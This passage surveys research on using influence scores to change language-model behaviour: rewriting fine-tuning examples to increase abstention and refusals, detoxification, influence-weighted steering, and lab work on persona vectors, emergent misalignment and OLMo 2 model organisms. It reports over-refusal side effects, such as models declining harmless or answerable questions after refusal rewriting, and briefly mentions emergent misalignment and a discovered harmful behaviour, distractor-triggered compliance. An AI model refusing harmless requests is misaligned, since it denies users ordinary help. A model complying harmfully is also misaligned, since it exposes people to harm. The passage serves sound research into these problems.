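Deletion is only one way to use a list of influential examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, noted that removing influential examples from a language model's data, or giving them more weight, often works little better than doing the same to random ones. This might be because the scores identify the wrong examples, or because changing an example's weight is a weak intervention. To test these explanations, they kept the selected examples the same and varied what they did with them.

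Their target was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four models, with 300 such questions as queries. They took 2.5 per cent of the data from each end of the ranking, then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their answers with abstentions. Every retraining run used the same data order.

Deletion and doubling gave unstable results that did not reliably beat random selection and sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. Other weights did not help. Rewriting had a much larger effect. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

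| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring examples rewritten | Lowest-scoring examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The models also declined more questions that they should have answered. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the lowest-scoring examples, the share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were correct fell from 77 to 68 per cent, while its overall accuracy stayed at 70 per cent.

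The influence formula can explain why rewriting is stronger. Let I(x, y) be the influence on f of extra weight on an example with question x and answer y. Deleting the example changes f by about −I(x, y)/n. Replacing the answer with y′ deletes one example and adds another, which gives

change in f ≈ [I(x, y′) − I(x, y)] / n

If the original answer has an influence of −2 and the new one +3, deleting the example raises f by 2/n and rewriting it raises f by 5/n. Luo and colleagues recomputed the scores after rewriting, using the original model, and found that the lowest-scoring examples had changed from negative to positive influence.

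The original scores mostly failed to predict the effect of reweighting examples, even though rewriting the examples succeeded. The scores seem to have been better at finding questions related to abstention than at predicting which way each example would push the model. Examples at both ends of the ranking were more related to unanswerable questions than the rest of the data. On OLMo2-1B, selecting examples by the absolute value of the score also worked well.

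In the same test on the smaller OLMo2 model, the two influence rankings beat TRAK, plain gradient products, gradient similarity, training loss and a linear probe of the model's activations, at least by the end of training. This is the clearest advantage over simpler baselines in any of these studies. But Luo and colleagues did not try having a language model read the data and pick out the unanswerable questions.

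They repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. Rewriting the examples with the highest influence scores as refusals raised the model's score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random examples left it at 0.80 and deleting the highest-scoring examples left it at 0.78. However, rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals also lowered the model's score from 0.52 to 0.25 on XSTest, which measures whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. Rewriting examples to encourage compliance lowered the score on the harmful prompts to 0.33 for the highest-scoring examples and 0.35 for random ones, so selecting by influence made little difference on that measure.

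### Toxic text

In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning toxic language. They argued that the usual fine-tuning on human preferences suppresses toxic replies but can leave the underlying associations in the model, and that ordinary use or an attack may bring them out.

"IF-Guide: Influence Function-Guided Detoxification of LLMs" reports that standard influence functions were ineffective at finding harmful training records, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' failure to find harmful examples with unscaled scores. The paper therefore adapts the method to estimate how much each token contributes to toxicity, adds a procedure for selecting toxic documents, and changes the training objective to suppress the harmful tokens. Working with tokens lets a developer keep the useful parts of a document instead of deleting all of it.

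Steering changes a trained model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters. Existing methods compare activations on two sets of text, such as toxic and non-toxic comments, and compute a map that moves activations from one set towards the other. They weight every example equally, even one that barely expresses the target concept. In *Steering by Influence*, Oxford researchers instead weighted each example by its influence on the concept, calculated separately for each layer.

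Their queries were pairs of completions to the same prompt, one with the concept and one without. Subtracting one completion's gradient from the other's removes much of what is specific to the prompt. The researchers tested the weights with two steering methods, and the table shows the results for one of them, LinEAS, which adjusts all the layers together. Toxicity is the percentage of replies that a language model judged toxic, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

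| Model and steering | Toxicity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, none | 34.4 | 55.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, equal weights | 9.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, influence weights | 1.8 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 26.8 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, equal weights | 10.1 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, influence weights | 5.2 | 55.4 |

The gains were smaller on two other sets of prompts. For Gemma, toxicity fell from 4.1 to 3.4 per cent on one and from 8.3 to 7.3 per cent on the other.

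With the other steering method, AcT, influence weights could badly damage the model. When the researchers steered Llama towards everyday objects such as balloons and churches, the equally weighted version produced the object in 25 per cent of replies and the influence-weighted version in 3 per cent. The influence-weighted model's MMLU score fell to 29 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers.

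Weighting the examples by how similar their activations are to the concept would take less compute. The researchers computed these similarities, which ranked the examples quite differently from influence, with a correlation of 0.32 between the two rankings. But they did not steer with the similarity weights, so we do not know whether influence weights work better. They also estimated the curvature from only 100 extracts of Wikipedia articles. Retraining would not have been a relevant check, because the weights determine how the steering map is built and the model's training data never changes.

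### Work at the laboratories

Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind have studied how to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, but neither group retrained a model without the passages it had found.

Anthropic's research on persona vectors comes closer to changing the data. It introduced the projection difference, a score that can be used before fine-tuning to flag examples likely to bring out an unwanted trait. Kowal and colleagues treat this score as an approximation to influence, although it uses neither gradients nor curvature. The bad-advice datasets that Paulo and colleagues used came from OpenAI research on emergent misalignment, which looked for the cause of the misalignment in the model's internal features. These research publications do not show whether any of the three companies uses influence scores when it prepares data for a released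 model.

Outside researchers can test such methods on a production model when its developer publishes the training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for OLMo. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, studied the stage of OLMo 2's training that uses pairs of replies to teach the model to prefer one over the other. They measured how the activations differed within each pair and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the activation change behind a given behaviour. By grouping behaviours and data with similar scores, they also found a harmful behaviour they had not specified in advance, which they named distractor-triggered compliance. They confirmed the attributions by retraining with modified data. Their method compares activations rather than computing influence functions.
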